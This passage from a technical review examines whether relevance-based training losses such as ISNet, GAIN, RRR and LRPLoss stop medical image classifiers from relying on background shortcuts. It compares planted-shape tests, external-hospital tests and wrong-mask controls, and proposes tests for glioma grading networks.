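| Method | Per spot | Per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Deep relevance regularisation | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Linear classifier on selected peaks | 75.5% | 78.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary network had learned a pattern that tended to give wrong answers on the other laboratory's data. Its relevance covered wide stretches of the spectrum, which suggests that it was using differences in the background signal rather than particular molecules. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that keeps the weights small, did not solve the problem. With the relevance penalty, the maps showed isolated peaks and were much more alike between laboratories.

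A gain of 40 points is far too large to be due to chance. But the linear classifier came within two points when scored per patient, a difference of about three patients in each laboratory. The gain seems to come from restricting the classifier to a few parts of the spectrum, and LRP was only one way to do that.

The test also could not rule out that a network was relying on differences in how the tissue blocks were prepared. Two blocks held all the breast tissue and two others held all the ovarian tissue, and both laboratories measured slices from the same four blocks. A difference in preparation could therefore appear in both laboratories' data and help a network pass the test. Sparsity would not prevent this if the difference affected only a few peaks. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say that only further experiments can establish whether the surviving peaks are biologically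 relevant.

### What could have caused the gains

The Graz+ result of 2022 more likely came from reduced overfitting to the scalp than from the removal of a shortcut. Removing a shortcut should lower accuracy on held-out scans from the same source or leave it unchanged, but Graz+ raised it. With only a few hundred scans, a network can memorise chance patterns in the scalp that don't help it classify new people, and a loss that confines its relevance to the brain leaves fewer such patterns to memorise. Tinauer and colleagues attribute the gain to the absence of misleading voxels, which is compatible with this explanation.

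Etmann and colleagues have better evidence that they removed a shortcut, because they tested their networks on another laboratory's measurements. Even so, networks trained with and without the loss differ in several ways. Graz+ moves relevance, may reward confidence, and was used with its own selection rule.

A control with a mask covering the whole image would separate the effect of location from the effect of confidence. $S$ would then always be 1 and the extra term would be just $-p$, which keeps any reward for confidence but favours no location. If accuracy rose as much as with the brain mask, location would not explain any of the gain. The equivalent control for deep relevance regularisation would penalise only the size of the logit.

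More recent trials have improved on parts of this design. *Learning To Focus* (Hossain, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports better classification on eight medical datasets with a penalty based on Grad-CAM, and its comparisons include networks trained on images with the background erased. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) penalised Grad-CAM relevance outside the boxes that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. In four networks, the share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. Average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks images with a disease above those without it, rose by three to seven points in three networks and fell slightly in the fourth. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once and caution that a better match with the boxes is not direct evidence that the heatmap shows what caused the prediction.

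A direct test for the Alzheimer's networks would be to replace the scalp in each scan with another person's and count how many diagnoses change. If Graz+ stopped the network from using the scalp, its diagnoses should change much less often than the ordinary network's.

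## Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can get a clearer answer by planting a shortcut themselves than they would by swapping scalps, because the networks may never have learned the suspected scalp shortcut. They add a simple shape to the background of every training image, using a different shape for each class, and train a network on the result. Then they test the network on three versions of held-out images: with the correct class's shape, with no shape, and with another class's shape.

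A network that relies on the planted shapes scores highest when they are in place, lower when they are absent, and lowest when they are switched, because the shapes then indicate the wrong answers. If a network ignores the shapes, it scores the same in all three tests. The scores do not depend on any heatmap, so the test can show when a loss has changed the heatmap but not the decision. Bassi and colleagues used this design to compare ISNet with eight other networks.

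### ISNet's loss

ISNet is an ordinary classifier trained with the loss $(1-P)L_{class} + P\,L_{map}$, where $L_{map}$ is the heatmap term and $P$ is 0.5 or 0.7 in the main experiments.

1. The program makes an LRP heatmap for every class, because a background feature can decide the answer by lowering the scores of the other classes. It uses LRP-epsilon, which keeps negative relevance, in every layer but the first.
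2. It drops the signs, so that evidence for and against a class counts equally, and divides every value by the average in the foreground (the dog, the face or the lungs).
3. It sets the foreground values to zero, sorts the rest from largest to smallest as $V_1, V_2, \ldots$, and takes a weighted average $r$ in which each value counts $d$ times as much as the one before it.
4. It turns $r$ into a penalty that is zero when the background has no relevance.

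With the settings that Bassi and colleagues used, steps 3 and 4 simplify to

$$r = \frac{\sum_i d^i V_i}{\sum_i d^i}, \qquad L_{back} = \ln(1+r)$$

The value of $d$ controls how much a small spot of relevance affects $r$. At $d=1$, $r$ is a plain average over the image, which dilutes the effect of a small marking. The COVID-19 and tuberculosis X-rays use $d=0.9$. At that setting, the 22 most relevant background pixels, in an image of about 50,000 pixels, have 90% of the weight.

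A network could lower this penalty without ignoring the background, either by increasing its foreground relevance or by shrinking the whole map to zero. A second term is meant to prevent both. It is zero while the total absolute relevance in the foreground stays within a range taken from the heatmaps of an ordinary network, and outside that range it grows with the square of the distance from it.

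LRPLoss, by contrast, uses only the positive relevance for the true grade. In preliminary experiments, Bassi and colleagues could not make networks resist background shortcuts using LRP rules that ignore negative evidence. They give no figures, but the failure suggests that LRPLoss may have the same problem, as may Graz+, which uses the z-plus rule.

### Dogs, X-rays and faces

The smallest experiment used photographs of pugs, Pekingese and Tibetan mastiffs, 240 for training and 201 for testing. Each breed's photographs had their own planted shape in their own corner. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the breeds. RRR is the input-gradient method of *Right for the Right Reasons*, and GAIN is the Guided Attention Inference Network, which trains on Grad-CAM maps. "Segmentation first" means one network erases the background and another classifies the rest.

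| Network | Shape kept | Shape removed | Shape switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Segmentation first | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Standard network | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |

The standard network classified 192 photographs correctly with the shapes kept, 89 without them and only 10 with them switched. (The paper's text gives its middle F1 score as 0.546, but 89 correct answers fit the table's 0.419 better.)

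ISNet's scores hardly changed. They are low, given that random guessing would score about 0.32, but a standard network trained and tested on photographs without shapes reached only 0.556. The task is hard with so few photographs, and ignoring the shapes does not seem to have lowered ISNet's scores.

RRR's results show why the switched test is necessary. RRR scored 0.548 without the shapes, almost the same as ISNet, so the two methods would have looked equally good if tested only on clean photographs. With the shapes switched, RRR scored 0.299, which shows that it still relied on them heavily.

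Bassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,932 chest X-rays, sorted into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy, and with 30,000 photographs of faces, in which the networks had to recognise smiles, rosy cheeks and high cheekbones. For the faces, "switched" means each shape appears only when its feature is absent.

| Network | X-rays: kept | X-rays: removed | X-rays: switched | Faces: kept | Faces: removed | Faces: switched |
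|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Segmentation first | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.557 |
| GAIN | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.633 |
| Standard network | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.974 | 0.641 | 0.398 |

With the planted shapes left in, the standard network and ISNet both scored 0.775 on the X-rays, so the test could not show that one of them was using the triangle in the corner.

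Steady scores alone do not show that a network resists the shapes, because a network that guesses at random also has steady scores. One of the other networks used ISNet's loss with gradient-times-input maps in place of LRP maps. Its scores on the faces were steady at 0.496, 0.499 and 0.503, but its training had never converged properly.

On the dogs, the same variant scored 0.550, 0.545 and 0.545, nearly matching ISNet. The dog classifiers had 19 layers, while those for X-rays and faces had 121, and gradients become noisy in very deep networks. In the shallower network, the design of the loss seems to have mattered more than the choice of LRP. RRR penalises the size of the background gradients, and a network can lower that penalty by shrinking all its gradients, including those in the foreground. ISNet's penalty compares the background with the foreground, so shrinking both doesn't lower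 it. Bassi and colleagues kept increasing the weight of RRR's penalty, but the gap between the three tests closed only when the network was performing close to chance. Šefčík and Benešová's glioma network has four convolutional layers, so gradient-times-input maps might be good enough for it.

ISNet did not need a finely tuned $P$. On the dog images, the shapes still influenced the network when $P$ was below about 0.3. From 0.3 to 0.7, its scores were stable and nearly equal in the three tests, and they began to fall at around 0.8.

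Bassi and colleagues chose each method's settings for high scores on validation images without shapes and a small gap between those scores and the scores with shapes. This gave every method some help and was fair to ISNet's rivals, but someone facing an unknown shortcut has no shortcut-free images to tune on.

### Spurious mapping

GAIN's results are the most worrying because its heatmaps looked right. Its loss has three parts, the first of which is the usual classification loss. The second erases the area that Grad-CAM highlights and penalises the network if it can still recognise the class, which encourages the heatmap to cover the whole object. The third compares the heatmap with the mask.

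Switching the planted shapes cut GAIN's F1 score on the dogs from 0.935 to 0.100, and LRP maps of the networks showed relevance on the shapes. Yet Grad-CAM maps of the same networks covered the foreground and showed no attention to the shapes. Bassi and colleagues call this spurious mapping, in which a network learns to produce clean Grad-CAM maps while its decisions still depend on the background.

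They trace the problem to Grad-CAM's assumption that each cell of its late-layer grid describes the patch of the image directly beneath it. In a deep network, each of these cells draws on a much larger area. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a common 16-layer network, that area is 212 pixels wide, almost the full width of a 224-pixel image. In deeper networks, it can cover the whole image.

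The layers in between can therefore carry information about a triangle in the corner to a cell in the middle of the grid. Grad-CAM then highlights the middle of the image, where the dog is. The highlighted area falls within the mask, even though the classifier can still use the triangle. Ordinary training doesn't reward moving information this way, but a penalty on Grad-CAM maps does, because it lets the network lower both parts of its loss at once.

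LRP traces the relevance from the middle cell of the late layer back through the earlier layers to the triangle, so this trick would not lower ISNet's penalty.

Bassi and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. They kept the negative values that Grad-CAM discards, converting them to absolute values, and added maps for all the classes, since GAIN maps only those present in the image. They also raised the weight of the mask comparison to as much as 10,000. None of these changes stopped GAIN from using the background.

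The test scores leave little doubt that GAIN relied on the shapes. The evidence for how this reliance was hidden is less direct because it comes from a disagreement between two kinds of heatmap. Erasing the triangle and recording which late-layer cells change would show how information about the triangle travels through the network.

A second Grad-CAM method, Hierarchical Attention Mining (HAM), failed in the same way. The networks trained on chest X-rays with planted shapes, and the test X-rays came from another hospital. HAM's AUC was 0.951 with the shapes and 0.627 without them, close to the standard network's 0.970 and 0.622. ISNet scored 0.700 both times. HAM's Grad-CAM maps still matched the lesions a radiologist had marked and showed little attention to the shapes. The comparison was uneven because HAM learned from only 1,769 lesion outlines for 112,179 X-rays, while ISNet had a lung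 mask for every image.

Spurious mapping does not always happen. In the Faster ISNet study, Bassi and colleagues trained GAIN on 120 dog breeds with a planted number for each breed, and its AUC stayed at 0.80 in all three tests. A researcher who penalises Grad-CAM maps can't know in advance whether spurious mapping will happen, and can't tell from the maps whether it has. It could have produced some of the improvement in the heatmaps of Faruqui and Dubey's chest X-ray networks.

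### Tests at other hospitals

Planted shapes are artificial, so Bassi and colleagues also trained the networks on X-rays without them and tested on images from other hospitals. The COVID-19 training images came from one hospital in Brescia, Italy, and the pneumonia and healthy images from Stanford, which gave the networks many natural shortcuts. ISNet had an F1 score of 0.773 in the external test, compared with 0.645 for segmentation first, 0.550 for RRR, 0.546 for the standard network and 0.466 for GAIN.

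The individual errors fit the idea that the standard network had learned a shortcut. That network mistook 608 of the 1,295 pneumonia X-rays for COVID-19, while ISNet mistook four. But ISNet also mistook 157 of 370 healthy X-rays for pneumonia.

This test's classes also came from different places, which is a weakness. The COVID-19 X-rays were from Spain, the pneumonia X-rays from a research hospital in Maryland, and the healthy ones from Maryland and Shenzhen, China. If the Maryland pneumonia images resembled the Brescia images in some irrelevant way, a network relying on that feature would do especially badly, and ISNet's advantage would look larger than it would elsewhere.

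The tuberculosis experiment avoids this problem. In training, the positive and healthy X-rays again came from different collections, but the external test took both classes from the same two sources, Shenzhen and Montgomery County in Maryland. These are the F1 scores:

| Network | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.974 | 0.738 |
| RRR | 0.839 | 0.663 |
| GAIN | 0.982 | 0.599 |
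| Segmentation first | 0.955 | 0.576 |
| Standard network | above 0.985 | 0.566 |

ISNet was among the lower scorers on the internal test but did best on the external one. The standard network's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.576, not far above guessing. One would expect these results if the background contained a strong shortcut, and they suggest an internal test is nearly useless for choosing between these networks.

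ISNet's score still dropped by 24 points. Some of that drop may reflect real differences between the patients, because the training cases came from a programme focused on drug-resistant tuberculosis, with most patients in eastern Europe. The rest could come from shortcuts inside the lungs, which ISNet does not penalise.

Segmentation first did badly on tuberculosis, even though it had resisted every planted shape. Its LRP maps showed relevance along the borders of the lungs and in the black area around them. Bassi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use the outline of the lungs, much as the Alzheimer's networks may have used the outline left by skull stripping. The segmenter's threshold also affected the external score, which would have been 0.631 with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3, but the validation images gave no reason to choose 0.5.

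Training a network on images with the background erased doesn't teach it to ignore the background, either. When Bassi and colleagues removed the segmenter from the finished COVID-19 system and gave the classifier whole X-rays, which ISNet is designed to take, the classifier's score fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

To see what ISNet used inside the lungs, a radiologist marked the lesions in 30 external X-rays without seeing the heatmaps. The most relevant area fell within a marked lesion in 18 of them: eight of ten for COVID-19, four of ten for pneumonia and six of ten for tuberculosis. ISNet had classified all 30 X-rays correctly, so agreement would probably be lower over the whole test set.

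### When the background holds no strong shortcut

ISNet did not help on tasks where the background held few clues to the correct label. On the face photographs without planted shapes, its F1 score was 0.795, compared with 0.802 for the standard network, a difference well within the margin of error.

The other such task used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Every class came from the same hospital, Stanford, so the background was less likely to reveal the label. Bassi and colleagues trained networks to recognise five lung conditions and X-rays with no findings, and tested them on X-rays from a hospital in Boston.

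| Network | AUC, Stanford validation images | AUC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.735 | 0.687 |
| Segmentation first | 0.779 | 0.721 |
| Standard network | 0.802 | 0.720 |

The difference on the Boston images is within the margin of error, but ISNet was clearly worse on the Stanford images. Losing the background can't fully explain the Boston result, because the segmentation-first method also lost the background there and matched the standard network. The penalty may have made the task harder to learn. It was probably also stronger than necessary, since Bassi and colleagues had tuned it on versions of the images with planted shapes.

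ISNet's largest deficit on the Boston images was for pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Its AUC was 0.690, against 0.783 for the standard network and 0.777 for the segmentation-first network. This may be because the signs of a pneumothorax lie near the edge of the lung, where a relevance penalty may discourage the network from using helpful features, as Graz+ may have done at the brain's surface. Segmentation first erases the background but leaves the edge available. Only 108 test X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so the deficit could be due to chance.

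A grading network trained on BraTS may have more to gain than the CheXpert networks did, because the grade in BraTS can often be predicted from the hospital.

### Faster ISNet

With a heatmap for every class, training the original ISNet on 120 dog breeds would have taken about two months. Faster ISNet, which Bassi and colleagues developed to solve this, needs about a day. It comes in three versions:

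- Dual ISNet starts from all the class scores at once and makes two maps, one with LRP-epsilon and one with z-plus. Positive relevance from one class can cancel negative relevance from another in the LRP-epsilon map, and the z-plus map guards against that.
- Stochastic ISNet maps one class per image, chosen at random, with a 50% chance of picking the class that has the highest score.
- Selective ISNet makes a single map of a quantity that depends on every class score, $\eta_c = \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the class with the lowest score.

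With two classes, $\eta_c$ is the difference between the two logits. A map that starts from $z_{HGG} - z_{LGG}$ would therefore show what moved a glioma network towards either grade, including any healthy tissue that lowered the other grade's score. LRPLoss could use this starting point with almost no extra computation, although it would also have to count negative relevance. All the ISNet versions train about equally fast with up to three classes, so speed is no reason to choose Faster ISNet for gliomas.

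On the 120 breeds, the standard network's AUC was 1.00 with the planted numbers, 0.547 without them and 0.454 with them switched. Each Faster ISNet's AUC barely changed across the three conditions, staying at about 0.91 for Dual, 0.86 for Stochastic and 0.80 for Selective. Adding penalties on the relevance at several intermediate layers raised Selective to 0.90 and Stochastic to 0.89. On the external COVID-19 test, Selective did best of the three, with an F1 score of 0.770, nearly equal to the original ISNet's, followed by Stochastic at 0.731 and Dual at 0.715.

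A standard network trained without planted numbers reached only 0.809 on the clean dog photographs, well below Dual ISNet and also below segmentation first, which reached 0.897. Ignoring the background evidently helped even without a planted shortcut, probably because, as with Graz+, the networks had fewer irrelevant details to memorise.

### From corner shapes to brain scans

Bassi and colleagues invented ISNet, ran all these comparisons, and tuned the competing methods. The gaps in the planted-shape tests are much too large to come from small tuning choices. The ranking in the external tests is less certain, because differences of about ten points might depend on such choices.

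They also trained almost all their networks from random weights, whereas many medical classifiers start from a network already trained on everyday photographs. This pretraining may make shortcuts worse. When they used pretrained weights for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, its F1 score on the X-rays with switched shapes fell from 0.327 to 0.031.

The planted shapes were bright, always in the same places and usually far from the foreground, so a network could separate them from the dog or the lungs fairly easily. A bright choroid plexus may lie next to a glioma and looks different in every patient, so a loss that stops a network from using a triangle in the corner may not stop it from using the choroid plexus.

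None of these experiments used glioma scans, but the design would transfer easily to the four networks that Šefčík and Benešová trained with and without LRPLoss. It would be enough to plant a small square in the healthy tissue of high-grade slices and a circle in that of low-grade ones, varying the positions from slice to slice. If LRPLoss works as intended, switching the shapes should reduce accuracy less as $k$ rises from 1 to 3.

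The effect of each loss would depend on where the shapes are placed. The tumour relevance score leaves out everything beyond the brain, so LRPLoss would not penalise a network for using a shape in the black area around the brain. ISNet would, because its background includes the whole image outside the mask. Neither loss is likely to penalise the use of a shape inside the tumour.

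## Whether better heatmaps go with better models

Planted shapes show directly whether a network relies on the background. Most studies of relevance losses don't include such a test. Instead, the researchers take a heatmap that moves into the marked region as a sign that the network will do better on unfamiliar data. A few groups have measured heatmaps and performance separately, and the two often don't improve together.

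### Heatmaps and accuracy on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), a team that included developers of GradMask, expected to find that networks which generalise well also have heatmaps on the right anatomy. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, they report that they now doubt it. They used three datasets, each with a shortcut that reversed between training and testing:

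- Synthetic images contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. In training, a box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer. In the test, the boxes were in the opposite corners.
- X-rays with and without an enlarged heart came from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts came from PadChest, and in the test 90% came from NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image.
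- X-rays with and without pneumonia were taken from the front or from behind. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test 90% had the other. Radiologists' boxes served as masks.

They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the masks. GradMask and RRR penalise gradients outside the mask. ActDiff gives the network each image twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between the internal features. The adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish the two sets of features, and trains the classifier to prevent this. The "masked" method trains on the shuffled images.

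Viviano and colleagues trained each version from ten random starts. To score a heatmap, they selected as many of its most relevant pixels as the mask contained, then divided the area of overlap between the selection and the mask by the area of their union. The scores below are for heatmaps made with integrated gradients, which averages the input gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

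| Method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the pneumonia experiment, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it had mostly learned to recognise the view. The same kind of network reached 0.76 when view and disease were unrelated. ActDiff recovered most of the lost performance, yet its heatmaps overlapped the boxes less than the ordinary network's did. Overlap also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04, with a second heatmap method, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

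The enlarged-heart results give more support to a link between better heatmaps and better models, because ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap. But the masked method had the highest AUC, although its overlap fell slightly when measured with two of the three heatmap methods. Across individual runs, AUC and overlap rose together on the synthetic images but not on either set of real X-rays.

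This evidence is limited. If the pneumonia boxes covered a tenth of the image, a random heatmap would score about 0.05, so all the pneumonia heatmaps may have been close to useless. AUC also depends on both how much a network relies on the view and how well it recognises pneumonia. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 could come from a network that had stopped using the view but never learned to recognise the disease. If so, its heatmap correctly showed that the network wasn't using the view. Viviano and colleagues, like Bassi and colleagues, also tuned every method on validation images that exposed the shortcut.

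The masked method's heatmaps also gave a false alarm on the synthetic images. They marked the box as relevant, even though the box was hidden during training and the network generalised well. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask can respond to similar features outside it. For example, a filter that detects the edges of a cross would presumably also respond to the edges of a box.

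Using the masks could hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. When hospital and disease were unrelated, ActDiff's AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training. GradMask improved the heatmap, raising the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, and its AUC was almost unchanged at 0.94.

### Correct, irrelevant and random regions

Even when accuracy and heatmaps improve together, the better focus may not have caused the better accuracy. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. VQA, or visual question answering, is the task of answering written questions about pictures. Networks trained for it often ignore the picture and give the most common training answer for that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because its common answers differ between training and testing.

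Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both penalise a network when its gradients favour image regions that people consider unimportant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the importance scores inverted, and then with random scores. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
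|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Training the networks on relevant regions improved their focus somewhat, but they were no more accurate than networks trained on wrong regions. The two kinds of network were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

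Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation: the extra loss made the networks fit the training data less closely. Training accuracy fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, and the networks stopped giving some of the common answers that would have been wrong in the test. To check this explanation, they tried a loss that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this loss applied to 1% of the training data, test accuracy reached 48.9%. On a dataset whose common answers were the same in training and test, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

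Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such tests are unfair to the methods. The image features given to these networks often lack the information that the marked region should contain, so a network gains little from using the right region. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods were much more effective. The missing post-contrast images may have limited LRPLoss in the same way.

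### A wrong-mask control for gliomas

The seven-point gain with LRPLoss could likewise have come from something other than better focus. A control network trained with the same loss and settings, but with the mask in the wrong place, would separate the effect of the tumour's location from other effects.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, where they used boxes around birds to train an internal layer and measured Grad-CAM heatmaps separately. Correct boxes raised the heatmaps' localisation score from 0.584 to 0.715, while boxes taken from other images raised it to 0.619, about a quarter of the gain. The location of the boxes therefore mattered for the heatmaps, but correct boxes did not improve accuracy, which was 74.8% with them and 74.9% with ordinary training.

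For gliomas, a mirror image of the tumour mask would be better than another patient's mask. It moves the outline to the same place in the other half of the brain and keeps its size and shape. Size matters because it affects the tumour relevance score, which affects the weight of each slice in training. Both versions would have to exclude slices in which the tumour crosses the midline. The mirrored region may also start with less relevance than the tumour, which would change the weights, so the control that keeps the weights without training the network to raise the score would still be useful.

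Ten runs of each version should be enough to detect an effect as large as seven points. If accuracy had a standard deviation of three points between runs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points.

If the mirrored masks raised accuracy as much as the correct ones, focus on the tumour could not explain the gain on BraTS. The correct masks could still be useful, because a network pushed towards healthy tissue might grade well by recognising the hospital or estimating the patient's age. Such a network should do worse on scans from another hospital than one trained with correct masks, so the control also needs an external test.

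### Guidance that changed what networks used

The best evidence that location can matter comes from Rao and colleagues, whose loss rewards almost the same fraction as the tumour relevance score. They used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite photographs. In the training images, all waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and all landbirds on land backgrounds. In the test images, both kinds of bird appear on either background.

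The training labels are therefore the same whether the task is to recognise the bird or the background, and only the mask indicates which one the network should learn. Rao and colleagues trained one version with relevance rewarded inside the bird's box and another with it rewarded outside, using boxes for only 1% of the training images. The table shows results for waterbirds on land, averaged over four runs. Each image has only two possible answers, so a network that classifies the background correctly will misclassify the bird.

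| Training | Bird right | Background right |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Relevance rewarded on the bird | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Relevance rewarded on the background | 37.2% | 62.8% |

This works much like a wrong-mask control. General regularisation should have moved both guided networks in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions. The effect is modest, because the network guided towards the bird still got 44% of these images wrong.

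A penalty on heatmaps may also be a weaker tool than changing the background itself. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that an input gradient describes only tiny changes around each training image. Suppose a scanner artefact is absent ($b=0$) or present ($b=1$), and the output depends on it as

$$f(b) = 3b^2 - 2b^3$$

The gradient, $6b(1-b)$, is zero with or without the artefact, so a gradient penalty does not penalise the network for using it, even though adding the artefact raises the output from 0 to 1. LRP-0 has the same weakness in ReLU networks, where its map equals the gradient times the input.

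Heo and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of models, penalising gradients makes a model ignore an irrelevant feature only if the model is also very smooth. That smoothness can prevent it from learning the useful features well. Their alternative, PGD-Ex, searches for the small change to the background that raises the loss most and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

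| Training | Digits beside a coloured decoy | Diseased leaves | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The two methods fail in different ways, which may be why they work so well together on the digits. The gradient penalty also weakened the response to the digit, while PGD-Ex has trouble when the background contains many pixels that each reveal the label. Healthy brain contains many pixels too, so the combination might work well for gliomas. The leaf and skin networks had four convolutional layers, like the network of Šefčík and Benešová. PGD-Ex would need only the masks BraTS already has.

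The worst-group figure for skin cancer does not show that accuracy fell on the cancers themselves. About half of the harmless lesions were photographed with a coloured patch, and ordinary networks used its absence as a sign of cancer. The combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. Removing a shortcut can make a network miss more disease, at least until it learns a better way to detect it.

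In *AIM: Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self-Supervised Masking*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) train a network to switch off parts of its own feature maps and classify from what remains, without expert masks or a heatmap penalty. For the bird datasets, an extra loss gradually reduces the active area to a target of 25% or 35%. The heatmap share below is the percentage of relevance that falls on the bird, and Waterbirds accuracy is for the worst group.

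| Network | Waterbirds-100: accuracy | Waterbirds-100: heatmap share | TravelingBirds: accuracy | TravelingBirds: heatmap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| AIM, three stages, 25% | 73.6 | 60.1 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| AIM, three stages, 35% | 77.1 | 57.2 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| AIM, two stages, 25% | 74.0 | 58.0 | 77.4 | 85.0 |
| AIM, two stages, 35% | 78.1 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.7 |

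Accuracy and focus both improve in most rows, as Alshami and colleagues report. But one version gained 37.5 points of accuracy on Waterbirds-100 with no change in the heatmap share, and 12 points on TravelingBirds while the share fell. AIM also adds layers to the network, so masking may not account for the whole gain. Without expert masks, AIM could keep healthy tissue that reveals a glioma patient's hospital.

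### Heatmap share as a measure of reliance

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the heatmap share itself shows how much a network relies on the background in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They generated six sets of artificial traffic-sign images, three with signs in their usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning on a country road, and three with random surroundings.

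Networks trained with the usual surroundings mostly had a slightly lower share of relevance on the sign, as expected. With Kernel SHAP, the differences in the expected direction ranged from 0.005 to 0.026. One network had a share of 0.659 when trained with random surroundings and 0.633 when trained with the usual ones. Grad-CAM gave the opposite order, with shares of 0.547 and 0.587, respectively.

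Changing the task had a bigger effect. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share rose by 0.03 to 0.08. They suggest that a network sorting signs of many shapes has to use the border between sign and background. So relevance outside the object can be legitimate, and it may be at a glioma's margin.

This test can't show how the share changes when networks rely heavily on the background, because these networks barely relied on it. Replacing the usual background with a random one lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, so a small difference in the heatmaps may have been correct.

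The test closest to glioma grading is *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks to distinguish gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours on 3,064 post-contrast slices from 233 patients. Their loss uses Grad-CAM heatmaps but no tumour masks, and it is lower when flipping or cropping a scan changes the heatmap in the same way.

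| Measure | Ordinary training | With heatmap loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Heatmap share in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Brightest point in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three measures add or remove pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and record the effect on the prediction. One improved, one worsened and one did not change, so there is no consistent sign that the more focused heatmaps described the networks better.

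These scores test whether the highlighted pixels matter, which is slightly different from testing whether the tumour matters. A network that relied on the skull could score well if its heatmap highlighted the skull. This is a real possibility because, as Akter and colleagues note, earlier researchers had predicted tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour. The study also used a single random seed, and the differences in the last three scores are no larger than the variation between groups of patients.

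### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may come from where the shortcut is. In Waterbirds it is in the background, so a mask can separate it from the bird. In VQA it was in the wording of the question, so highlighting a region of the picture could not have removed it. A mask could only partly remove the X-ray shortcuts, because a different hospital or view changes the whole image, including the part inside the mask. A different scanner does the same in BraTS.

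Whether better heatmaps go with better models also depends on the explanation method. Rao and colleagues obtained their Waterbirds results with B-cos networks, whose heatmaps exactly summarize the calculation behind the output. Such heatmaps are harder to change without changing the decision than Grad-CAM maps are, as the spurious mapping in the ISNet experiments showed. LRP lies between the two, and how tightly it constrains the network depends on the propagation rule.

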